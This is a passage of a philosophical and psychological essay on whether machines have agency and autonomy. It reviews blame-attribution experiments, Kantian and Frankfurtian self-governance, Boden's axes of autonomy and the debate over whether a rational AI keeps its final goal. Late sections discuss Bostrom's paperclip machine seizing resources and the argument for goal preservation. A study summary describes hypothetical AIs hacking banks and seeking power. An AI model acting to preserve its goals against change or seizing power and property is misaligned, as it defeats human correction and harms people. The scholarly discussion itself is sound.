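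Floridi and Sanders used levels of abstraction to argue that computers are or may soon be moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), by Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, uses the same levels, but to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

### The intentional stance

Dennett suggests describing a system in whichever way best predicts what it will do. He distinguishes three stances an observer can take. From the physical stance, the observer predicts the system's behavior from its physical make-up. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as having beliefs and desires and expects it to do what makes sense given them.

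The intentional stance is very useful when playing against a chess program. Hardly anyone could predict the program's next move from the currents in its chips, and even its programmers would find it slow to work through the code by hand. An opponent who assumes the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are can predict at once that it will take an undefended queen.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considers whether everything counts as an agent if its behaviour can be predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction would be correct, but people could already make it without giving the lectern any beliefs. Ascribing desires to a robot vacuum is slightly more useful. An owner who supposes that it wants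 to recharge will know where to look for it when the battery is low, although predicting its behaviour from its design (the design stance) works almost as well.

Sullins's condition of apparent intention resembles Dennett's intentional stance but is stricter. Sullins requires behaviour so complex that people are forced to explain it by an intention to do good or harm, while Dennett requires only that attributing beliefs and desires of any kind improves prediction. The chess program meets Dennett's condition but not Sullins's, because its opponent has no reason to think it intends good or harm.

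### Agency relative to a frame of reference

Abel and colleagues argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency that are common in biology and philosophy, and look for the choice in each:

- An agent is an individual with a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
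- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not supply the energy for its fall. In a formal model of causes, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- An agent has goals. Since an observer can find some goal in anything, even a rock that rolls downhill, they need a principle for picking out the meaningful ones.
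- An agent adapts. One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another may say that a system with a fixed response to each input never adapts at all.

Because all four conditions need such choices, the paper concludes that agency does too. It presents the argument as purely philosophical and leaves a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work.

Abel and colleagues make a strong case that observers have to make choices, but a weaker case that those choices are arbitrary. An investigator who models how a robotaxi got past a row of cones, but leaves out the remote worker who suggested the path, will conclude that the path came from the car's program alone. This frame is worse than one that includes the worker, because it omits something that affected the route. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the intentional stance might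 supply a rule, which is to pick the frame that predicts or explains best. If that rule is a good one, some frames are better than others.

### A fact about the machine or about the observer?

Agency depends on a frame of reference, but that does not make it a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is motionless relative to the seat and moving relative to the platform, and both are facts. Similarly, an observer chooses whether to watch MENACE for one game or for a hundred, but whether its results improve over the hundred does not depend on the observer.

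Observers can also be wrong about agency by their own standards. Someone who credits a humanoid with folding a sheet would withdraw the claim on learning that a remote worker was moving its arms. Sullins notes that people anthropomorphise robots easily. Experimenters can study how people come to ascribe agency separately from whether they are right.

Dennett argues that the intentional stance picks out real patterns that other descriptions miss. He imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and voice as he orders shares, without referring to his beliefs. But if they do not see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something true about the world. The philosopher Christian List makes a similar case for the reality of free will.

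In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) looks for agency in how a system is organised, and calls this theory a falsifiable research programme. The theory defines an autonomous system as one that regenerates the constraints holding it together while material passes through it. A living cell, for example, rebuilds its own membrane. A robot vacuum can recharge its battery but cannot grow a new brush, so it would seem to lack autonomy in this sense, however well it cleans. Agency also requires the system to anticipate events and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings.

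The theory suits questions about what living things have in common, but it could rank a bacterium above a coding agent that had built an operating system. It also leaves some choices to the observer, since Amahury J. wants claims about agency to specify the scale at which they apply.

The agency that someone ascribes to a machine depends on their purpose, which helps determine which description is useful, and on the machine and its circumstances, which determine whether that description is true. A householder who wants to know where a robot vacuum will go next can reasonably treat it as looking for dirt. An engineer who wants to know why it keeps getting stuck will do better to treat it as a set of sensors and rules.

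### Johnson and Noorman's alternative

Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman base their account of a machine's agency on its relation to the people behind it, not on how well it succeeds. Their *Artefactual Agency and Artefactual Moral Agency* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of agency, which Tollon sets out.

A machine has causal agency if it helps people bring something about. The system that keeps a spacecraft pointed the right way has this kind of agency, even though it is far from its makers. Johnson separates such devices from simple tools because their design includes what people intend them to do. Unlike a hammer, a search engine has the steps for doing its task built into it.

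A machine has surrogate agency, or "acting for" agency, if it performs a task on someone's behalf without that person specifying each action. For example, people used to telephone a stockbroker to buy shares, and now a trading program can buy them within limits the user sets. Johnson and Noorman compare such a machine to a lawyer who represents a client. They reserve the remaining kind, autonomous agency in the moral sense, for humans.

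If a trading program doubles its profits, Sullins's argument implies that people can ascribe more agency to it. On Johnson and Noorman's account, the program has become a better surrogate but has the same kind of agency as before. Their account fits this case better, because making money was always the client's goal. It also avoids the problem with the fuse, because being reliable does not change the kind of agency a device has.

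Johnson and Keith Miller add that a traffic light does not have the same moral standing as a police officer just because both can direct cars. Sullins could agree, since the traffic light shows no sign of intention or duty. He and Johnson would disagree about a robot that noticed a child about to run into the road and held back the cars. Sullins would call the robot a moral agent if people could make sense of its behavior only by supposing that it had a duty to the child. Johnson would still trace that behavior to the intentions of the robot's designers and users.

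The comparison with a lawyer is limited because a lawyer accepts a client, can refuse an instruction and answers to a professional body, while a trading program does none of these. "Acting for" is also a very broad category. Automatic emergency braking acts for a driver when it stops a car, and a coding agent acts for a developer when it rewrites a program overnight, but the coding agent makes many more choices. Sullins's graded idea can express that difference if it accounts for how varied the tasks are as well as how often the machine succeeds.

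According to Tollon, Johnson holds that the intentions of designers and users together wholly determine the kind of intentionality a computer system has. This plausibly accounts for a trading program's purpose, since people decided what it would trade and for whom. It is less plausible as an account of each trade, because they left the program to choose trades based on prices that nobody had seen when they started it.

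## Experiments on how people see machines that act alone

Sullins and Johnson disagree about how much agency people should ascribe to a machine that works without an operator. Psychologists have studied how much agency people actually ascribe to such machines, often by giving two groups the same machine and telling only one group that a person controls it.

People can judge separately whether a machine caused an outcome, whether it has a mind, and whether it deserves blame. A falling branch can cause a dent in a car without having a mind, and a dog that knocks over a vase has a mind but deserves little moral blame. Psychologists often divide mind into agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel).

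### Blame for robots at work

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) found that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and others less.

Furlough, Stokes and Gillan reported a similar result in *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021). They surveyed 164 people using 18 hypothetical scenarios, according to Inverse. The researchers' university, NC State, said that participants usually blamed the robot when they read that it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors, summarizes the study more cautiously. It reports that people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human.

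### One robot, two descriptions

Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, showed 80 adults the same four-minute video of a robot called Robovie helping a man design a rock garden. They all saw a photograph of a hidden room where an experimenter had sat. Half read that the experimenter was only observing, and half read that the experimenter controlled Robovie's speech, movement and gaze.

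On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated Robovie's agency at 2.95 on average if they thought it acted by itself and 1.38 if they thought the experimenter was operating it. The difference between the averages was 1.08 times the typical spread of the scores (*d* = 1.08), and psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.8 large. The ratings differed most on whether Robovie could make plans (by 2.4 points) and least on whether it could tell right from wrong (by 0.8).

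Credit for the garden ideas followed the same pattern. Robovie got 3.05 when it seemed to act by itself and 1.33 when it did not (*d* = 1.09), while the experimenter got 0.88 and 4.05 respectively. Robovie's programmer also got more credit when the robot seemed autonomous (3.98 compared with 2.75), which fits Alterman's point about preparation.

Children responded differently when a robot did something wrong. In *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot* (Lopez-Mobilia, 2015), 67 five- and seven-year-olds watched a small robot punch down a tower of blocks that another child had supposedly built. For some, an experimenter held a controller wired to the robot and claimed to be making it move, while for the others the robot seemed to move by itself.

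The children ascribed more mental abilities to the self-moving robot (1.54 compared with 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 3) and were more likely to think it had knocked the tower down on purpose (*d* = 0.60). But they blamed the robot about equally in both cases, at 1.75 and 1.60. They blamed the experimenter far more when the experimenter held the controller (*d* = 1.45). Of the 34 children who saw the controller, 27 held both the robot and the experimenter at least partly to blame. Lopez-Mobilia also found signs of an indirect effect, in which apparent autonomy led children to see intentions in the robot and so to blame it, but this effect was only just statistically significant.

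Ratings of different machines also suggest that people see less agency in a machine when a person operates it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a survey in which people saw the least agency in Beam, a telepresence robot that lets a person see and talk through it from somewhere else. The Roomba robot vacuum came last for experience. The Beam result is weaker evidence than Gary's because Beam also looks unlike the other machines. Participants also gave every machine in the survey less agency than a frog.

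### Causing harm and deserving blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge cause and blame separately. About 160 adults in Britain and the United States each read one of three stories in which an AI system takes money by hacking bank accounts. The stories differ in who chose the goal and who chose the method. Participants then rated the AI and its user from 0 to 100.

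| Who chose what | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants still rated an AI that only followed orders at 62 as a cause, but at 47 for blame. Both ratings were higher when the AI chose the method, and blame rose more. In that story, participants rated the AI well above the user as a cause, with an effect size of 0.69 for the difference between the paired ratings. Autonomy may not explain the whole change, because the user is a criminal when ordering a bank hack but not when only asking for money.

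Letting the AI choose its own goal made almost no further difference to how participants judged it. In the last story, the AI decides to seek power and hacks the banks to get the money to do so. This brings it much closer to full autonomy than an AI that someone has told to make money, and philosophers treat the difference as major.

Participants judged humans more harshly than machines with the same freedom. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack the banks. The person scored 93 as a cause and 94 for blame, compared with 80 and 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) also reports somewhat less blame for a robot than for humans in nearly all its comparisons. Participants in that study blamed the robot less when its decision led to harm than when it did not, even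 though people tend to blame humans more for worse outcomes.

People may also give more weight to a machine's closeness to the harm than to its freedom from control. When Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, participants rated the tool higher than the model on both causation (78 to 69) and blame (79 to 70). Yet the model had directed the tool step by step, so the tool resembled a telerobot.

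### Planning without feeling

Calling a machine autonomous can change how people see it. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave 145 people short descriptions of accidents, such as one in which a worker at a car plant is impaled on a metal rod. The descriptions were identical except that some involved an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On a seven-point scale, people rated the robots 0.27 points higher than the machines for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame.

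These differences are small. The blame score averages answers about whether the robot caused the accident, was morally responsible for it and was blameworthy, so it cannot show which of the three went up.

Dawtry and Callan repeated the experiment with 143 people and added questions about emotions and other feelings. Ratings of agency and blame rose again, by 0.30 and 0.35 points, but ratings of experience stayed close to the bottom of the scale for both robots and machines. People can apparently blame a robot without thinking that it can feel anything. Gary found something similar in interviews with 48 adults. They were more willing to say that a situation was unfair to Robovie when it seemed to act by itself, but they denied that it could experience unfairness.

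### Independence and competence

A machine that works alone often also looks capable, so it is hard to tell which of these qualities people are responding to. For *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some used the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded voice.

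People ascribed much more mind to the self-driving car than to the ordinary one (*d* = 1.44), and still more to Iris (*d* = 0.65). But the questions were about how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A self-driving car does some of these things better than an ordinary car, so a high score might reflect a fair judgment of what the car can do rather than a belief that it has a mind.

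Another car then hit theirs in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. People blamed the self-driving car more than the ordinary one (*d* = 1.29), though the blame score also included blame for the car's designers and manufacturer. They blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car (*d* = 0.44), even though they thought Iris had more of a mind. Waytz and colleagues explain this by how competent Iris seemed. People trusted Iris more, and when two parties might be at fault, observers tend to blame the one that seems less competent.

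Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes research in which participants read about real cases of wrongdoing by AI, such as racist automatic labels on photographs. Sometimes they were also told the AI's name, age, height and hobby. The more humanlike the AI's mind seemed, the more participants tended to blame it, and the less they blamed the company when they had to divide the blame.

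Dawtry and Callan came closer to varying competence directly. They told 282 people about a military robot with either better or worse sensors, navigation and target tracking, and then about a raid in which it fired and a girl died. Participants attributed much more agency to the more sophisticated robot (*d* = 0.99) but blamed it only slightly more (*d* = 0.33). The better robot also had less human oversight, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of competence.

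The experiments suggest that people attribute more agency, causation and blame to machines that appear independent. The evidence is most consistent for agency, and there are some exceptions for blame. *Who is responsible?* cites a study in which people held partners more responsible when they perceived them as having less agency. Apparent competence also seems to raise perceived agency, but its effect on blame depends on who was at fault, and these experiments don't separately measure its effect on judgments of causation. None of them tests Sullins's idea that agency may be ascribed in proportion to success. Testing it would require showing people equally independent machines that succeed at different rates.

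### Where the rest of the blame goes

People can blame a machine more without blaming the humans involved any less. In Dawtry and Callan's experiments on accidents, the safety manager got the same blame whether a robot or a machine was involved. The officer who sent the military robot into the raid scored about 5 out of 7 for blame however sophisticated the robot was, while the robot scored 3 to 3.5.

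People who hand over the driving seem to escape some blame. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that participants blamed drivers more than users of autonomous vehicles that caused identical harm. As the human became less involved, participants shifted blame to others. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to their bank story, participants blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same as before.

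A machine's perceived lack of autonomy can also increase the blame on the person working with it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank. The team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. Participants held the human more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, with effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71. They did so even when asked to imagine being the human.

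Nyilasy and colleagues traced the effect to autonomy, which they connect with free will, the ability to choose among options without much outside constraint. Participants thought the AI had less autonomy than a human colleague would have. The degree of mind they attributed to the AI did not explain the result. So a loan program that works without an operator may still seem unfree to people who assume that its instructions and safeguards limit its choices.

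### When observers are wrong

These experiments can show what leads people to think a machine has a mind or to blame it, but not whether they are right to do so. Gary's two groups read different descriptions and then watched the same video, so at most one description was true. Each group's ratings still fitted the description it had read.

In an earlier experiment, Robovie miscounted the items that participants had found in a scavenger hunt and refused them a $20 prize. In interviews, 65 percent of participants said the robot was at least partly to blame, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Robovie seemed to act by itself, but a researcher was secretly controlling it, so the participants were reacting to apparent autonomy.

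Watching a robot closely may not help people tell whether a person or AI is controlling it. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people eight clips of a humanoid talking and gesturing. A person operated it in some clips, and AI controlled its speech, face and movements in the others. Participants rated each clip from −10 (certainly AI) to 10 (certainly human), and the average ratings for the two kinds differed by only 0.34. Participants relied on cues such as natural speech, timing, and whether the gestures matched the words. The clips lasted 40 seconds at most, so people might do better in a long conversation.

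Most of the other evidence comes from written stories, known as vignettes. Researchers can change one detail at a time, but the stories tell readers outright that a machine is autonomous, while witnesses to a real accident would have to work that out. Readers also may not accept what they are told. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tried to vary how autonomous a machine seemed, but dropped that part of the analysis after finding that the attempt had not worked.

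Results from on-screen experiments may also fail to carry over to real robots. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), how researchers described a robot and how it behaved affected how much mind people attributed to it in virtual settings, but not in the real world. The children in Lopez-Mobilia's study met a real robot, and the wire and controller did change how much mind they saw in it, perhaps because a wire is harder to overlook than a sentence of description. Carro and Lagnado add that people's answers about a fictional bank theft may not match how they would act after a real one, when they might have lost money or be serving on a jury.

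## What full autonomy would require

To be fully autonomous, a machine must be able to choose its own goal, though people in Carro and Lagnado's experiment judged an AI much the same whether or not it did. Immanuel Kant and the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt each gave a well-known account of how people govern themselves, and both accounts allow that parents, schools and circumstances shape those people.

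### Kant and the law one gives oneself

For Kant, an autonomous agent gives itself the law, and that law must be one that could hold for every rational agent. This idea is easily mistaken for permission to do as one likes, a mistake that *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) compares to that of a child who answers that two plus two is five and boasts that this is his autonomous choice.

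Suppose a shopkeeper gives correct change only because she fears that customers will catch her cheating. Her rule depends on that fear, so she would drop it if they couldn't catch her. Kant called this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy. If she instead gives correct change because she judges that anyone in her position should, her own reason supplies the rule. Her parents may have taught her to be honest, but that doesn't matter as long as she now sees the reason for it herself.

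Physical causes are a harder problem for Kant, because he thought that outside causes do not determine a free will. He answered that people can see themselves from two standpoints, as part of nature and as beings who act for reasons. Hooker and Kim give a modern version, in which an action has two explanations. A hiccup has only a physical cause, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can be explained both by causes in the brain and by the person's reasons. Hooker and Kim admit that this may not fully settle the conflict between freedom and determinism. Even a stricter Kantian, who wants real independence from natural causes, does not need radical autonomy, since Kant held that impulses affect human choices without determining them.

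Kant's autonomy is not quite full autonomy, because he thought that reason leads everyone to the same basic moral principle. That leaves people less to decide than the phrase "decide for oneself" suggests.

### Frankfurt and the desires people endorse

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as whichever first-order desire leads them to act. A second-order volition is a person's desire that a particular desire be their will.

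An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to stay clean, and he wishes the second desire would win. This wish is a second-order volition, and when he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a will he does not want. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if they have no second-order volitions and do not care which desire moves them. Course notes from Pomona College explain that neither has free will on this account, because the addict's will conflicts with his second-order volition and the wanton has none for the will to match.

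The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Frankfurt's account with others on which people govern themselves when what moves them is in harmony with their own point of view. On a strict version of this view, an addict who does not object to being one governs himself, even if he could not resist the drug. The origin of a person's higher-order attitudes also makes no difference. A nurse who wholeheartedly wants to care for people is therefore self-governed even if she got that wish from her mother, also a nurse. So this account does not require radical autonomy either.

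Some philosophers think reflective endorsement is not enough for autonomy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life and endorses it, but she seems unable to question the values by which she judges it. Requiring her to endorse those values too would raise the same question about whatever she used to judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* report that Frankfurt responded to such worries by appealing first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to satisfaction, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance to one's motives.

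This kind of satisfaction would be very easy to build into a machine. An engineer could give a robot vacuum a second setting that registers approval of its drive to clean, and the vacuum would never resist. It would be odd to say that the vacuum now governs itself, since it cannot consider whether cleaning is worth doing.

According to other accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are autonomous only if they can evaluate their motives in light of everything else they believe and want, and adjust those motives accordingly. The vacuum lacks this ability. If teachers removed it from a student by indoctrination, she would be under their control and not her own. These accounts describe something close to full autonomy, because they treat the ability to change one's mind as part of self-government.

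### Independence from every influence

Galen Strawson argues in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that nobody can fully determine their own character. Suppose a nurse decides to become more patient because she values kindness. To be truly responsible for how she has chosen to be, she must also have chosen the principle behind that decision, which Strawson calls P1. She could only have chosen P1 using an earlier principle, P2, and so on without end. Since she cannot complete an infinite series of choices, he concludes that true self-determination is impossible. He makes the same point in *The Impossibility of Ultimate Moral Responsibility* by saying that a truly self-determining person would have to be *causa sui*, the cause of themselves.

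She could stop the series by making a first choice based on no principle, but then nothing would favour kindness over cruelty, and she might as well toss a coin. The choice would no longer depend on her upbringing, but it also wouldn't depend on anything she cares about, so it is hard to see why it would be *her* decision.

Radical autonomy is independence from every outside influence, which is not quite the same as choosing one's whole character. A being that had always existed, with no maker, parents or teachers, would have a character that it never chose but that nothing outside it had given it. Such a being does not seem contradictory. To be radically autonomous, however, it would also have to ignore its surroundings, because even moving away from a fire would mean that the fire had influenced it. Radical autonomy may therefore be coherent, but only for an agent that cannot respond to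 facts, and this kind of autonomy would be useless for deciding how to live.

Incompatibilists hold that people do not govern themselves if causes beyond their control fully explain what they do. But even they need not require freedom from all outside influence. Someone torn between medicine and music might owe both ambitions to her parents, and an incompatibilist can accept that influence as long as the past does not determine which one she chooses.

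### Boden's three aspects of control

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, later a chapter in a 1996 book, looked for a kind of autonomy that machines could have. She began with two intuitions that pull in opposite directions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained an ant's winding path as a series of simple reactions to obstacles, which suggests that the ground controls the ant. But a robot that ignores the ground and follows a plan in its program looks like a puppet. Boden's answer is that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on three aspects of how an agent controls its behaviour:

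- *Experience.* The agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms that guide it, so that it does not react only to what is in front of it. Two agents that started out identical may then respond differently to the same thing.
- *Self-generation.* The mechanisms arose within the agent and were not imposed from outside.
- *Reflection.* The agent can examine its own mechanisms and selectively change them.

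Behaviour can be self-generated without being learned from experience. Boden illustrates this with Boids, simulated birds that each follow three rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the speed of nearby birds and move towards the centre of the group. Together they form a flock that divides around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. Although no Boid has learned anything, the flocking is self-generated because nobody specified it in the design.

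Boden also describes simulated robots whose control networks evolve over many generations. If a robot has both eyes and whiskers but does not need the whiskers for its task, the network may lose its connections to them and use the freed parts of the network for vision. The engineers set up the process but did not decide that the robot would stop using its whiskers.

Wheeler treats the three aspects as the axes of an "autonomy space", in which a machine is more autonomous the higher it scores on each axis. He points out that self-organisation also occurs in slime moulds and some chemical reactions, so it cannot be enough by itself. The axes also have no common unit, so there is no way to compare the overall autonomy of a robot that learns a great deal but never reflects with that of one that reflects but learns little.

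Still, the axes are useful for comparing a robot vacuum that maps its rooms with a coding agent.

| Axis | Robot vacuum | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Low. It remembers the floor plan. | Moderate. What happens during a job changes what it does next. |
| Self-generation | Low. Engineers wrote its rules, although its exact path also depends on the furniture. | Moderate. Most of its methods formed during training, and nobody wrote them out. |
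| Reflection | Almost none. | Moderate. It can criticise and change its plan, but not usually the model underneath. |

The agent's grade for experience depends on what counts as its own past. The same training shaped every copy of the underlying model, so it does not make one copy different from another. If two copies work overnight on different programs, their records will differ, and they may respond differently to the same request in the morning. Deleting the records removes the difference, unless someone has used them to train the model further.

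*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes current AI agents that reflect by critiquing their own outputs and changing course, which a robot vacuum does not do. But an agent can reflect on how to do a job, for example by deciding its code is too slow and rewriting it, without ever considering whether the job is worth doing.

### A life-plan of one's own

Wheeler thinks Boden's aspects do not add up to full autonomy. They suggest individual goals and a view of the world that the agent can change, but they underemphasize the ability to form a life-plan and revise it in response to experience and evidence. The coding agent plans its night's work in detail, but when the work is finished, it has no plan for what to do next and waits for someone to give it another job.

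A machine with a life-plan would raise further problems, such as what makes the plan its own and whether the machine would have to be conscious. Wheeler suggests starting with the more manageable question of whether an AI system could acquire new "pro-attitudes", the values, desires and beliefs that make an agent favour some things over others. He cites Fay Niker, Peter Reiner and Gidon Felsen, who propose that the brain acquires them by Bayesian inference, a method for updating probabilities in light of new evidence. Computers already use this method for other purposes.

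Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that writing novels is a worthwhile project for it, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then finds a year of writing tedious, and it considers this twice as likely if the project is not worthwhile as if it is. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one half:

4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

The agent's confidence falls to about 67 percent. The arithmetic is easy, but the agent could do it only after deciding that tedium counts against a project, which required some idea of what makes a project worthwhile. Bayesian inference can therefore revise a life-plan when the agent already has a standard for judging it, but it is less clear how such inference could revise the standard itself.

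### Why a rational machine might never change its final goal

Several writers on the future of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, have argued that a rational machine would keep whatever final goal it started with. Totschnig calls this the finality argument. With the assumptions that its critics have drawn out, it goes like this:

1. A rational agent has a well-defined final goal and always chooses the action that it expects to serve that goal best.
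2. The goal is separate from the agent's understanding of the world, so learning more does not change it.
3. The agent can predict which actions would change its goal.
4. Changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
5. So the agent will never change its final goal.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose final goal is to make paper clips. Engineers often represent such a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Suppose the score is the number of paper clips. The machine predicts that it will make a million paper clips if it keeps this goal, but only 10,000 paper clips and five million staples if it switches to a goal of making staples. It keeps its goal because it scores both options with its current utility function, which counts only paper clips.

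The conclusion is a little too strong, because changing a goal can sometimes be the best way to achieve it. If a rival factory promised to make two million paper clips if the machine started caring about staples instead, the machine should accept. But it would be giving up its goal in order to achieve it, which is not the kind of reconsideration that full autonomy involves.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, a machine becomes far more intelligent than people and turns the universe into paper clips because it never doubts its goal. The same reasoning supports the hope that a machine whose goal is to serve humanity would do so forever.

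People seem to change their final goals, as when someone leaves politics to raise a family. Defenders of the argument reply that human minds are an inconsistent mixture of instincts and social influences, so such a person never had one final goal. They add that we shouldn't expect a well-designed machine to have human habits. Totschnig grants that both replies have some force, but makes a different objection.

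### Totschnig: goals depend on beliefs

Totschnig rejects the premise that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world. He argues that what a goal means depends on that understanding. Following Steve Petersen, he asks whether something shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip once the machine making them has used up all the paper and everyone who might clip it. If the machine decides that it is not, it will stop well before it has turned the universe into paper clips.

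Precise technical language would not solve the problem. An engineer could specify the size of a paper clip in metres, but scientists define the metre using light, a vacuum and the second, which all depend on physical theories. Totschnig compares a machine whose theories have changed to someone today who is given instructions that refer to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning released. That person would have to decide whether to give up or work out what the writer would have wanted if the writer had known modern chemistry.

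Totschnig counts this reinterpretation as full autonomy for all practical purposes, because no one can predict where it will lead. That seems too generous. An executor interpreting an old will may reach a conclusion that would have astonished the person who wrote it, but the executor is still trying to carry out that person's wishes. A machine could likewise reinterpret "paper clip" many times without deciding for itself what to pursue.

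Totschnig's other argument is that a machine with general intelligence would adopt only goals it considered valid. It would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its authority from some value it serves, so it would judge goals by the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about where values come from, and Totschnig considers four main answers: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual's own will. Whichever is correct, he expects a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values in that source.

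This is much closer to deciding on one's own goals, and Totschnig calls it incontrovertible. But it depends on a step that his opponents can reject, from knowing that goals need a justification to caring whether one's own goal has one. A historian can understand why medieval knights valued honour in battle without wanting any for herself. In the same way, Bostrom's machine might understand every theory of value and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do when it tries to take their property. Totschnig needs to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not be like this.

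Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against imagining future AI as human. Totschnig replies that they wrongly imagine it as a larger version of today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), commenting on Totschnig's paper, suggests that the debate assumes there is a correct human self-image to project onto future AI, and asks whether projecting one is a meaningful aim.

### Dennis: how programmers represent goals

The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She rejects two other premises of the finality argument: that the agent can predict which actions would change its goal, and that it always chooses the action it expects to serve the goal best.

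A machine cannot perfectly predict the effects of its actions, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. Even a machine that only ever maximises its utility function can therefore change that function by mistake. For example, it might install an update to make itself faster, and the update might also alter how it scores outcomes.

A machine could change its final goal by installing the wrong update. This refutes the claim that a rational machine will *never* change its final goal, but it does not make the machine fully autonomous, because the machine did not decide on the change. In the same way, a man who loses all interest in his career after a blow to the head has not decided to live differently.

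Dennis's point about how machines choose actions is more promising. A machine with little time may take an action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Another may prefer a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state of the world that the machine either has or has not brought about. A machine whose goal is *enough* paper clips can reach that goal, and then it needs another. Machines like these might sometimes change their goals on purpose, because they do not simply compare every future by one score.

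Dennis notes that researchers have no widely agreed way for a machine to add new goals to the list it chooses from. Totschnig thinks values would guide the choice of goals. Dennis finds that existing systems mostly use values to limit what a machine does, as in Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target. She sees no reason in principle why values could not also lead a machine to take up new goals.

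She also questions whether full autonomy requires changeable final goals. A machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there are enough, then switch to building hospitals, and later decide that people need company more than hospitals. Dennis expects many people would call this machine fully autonomous, although its highest goal never changes.

A machine that cannot reconsider whether to serve humanity is not fully autonomous by Totschnig's definition. But whether an agent meets that definition depends on how its highest goal is described. A politician who left office to raise her family could say that all she ever wanted was to live well, and that she only changed her mind about how. If "living well" counts as a final goal, hardly anyone ever changes theirs. The finality argument would then be true of people too, but it would hardly help us predict what they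 will do. "Serve humanity" is so vague a goal that working out what it means can amount to deciding what to live for.

### Motivations of one's own

Computer scientists have their own definition of autonomy based on goals. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, divide everything into objects, some of which are agents, some of which are autonomous agents. An object has features and things it can do. It becomes an agent when it has a goal or serves someone else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can produce new goals. In their notation, the requirement is simply

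*motivations* ≠ { },

meaning that the agent has at least one.

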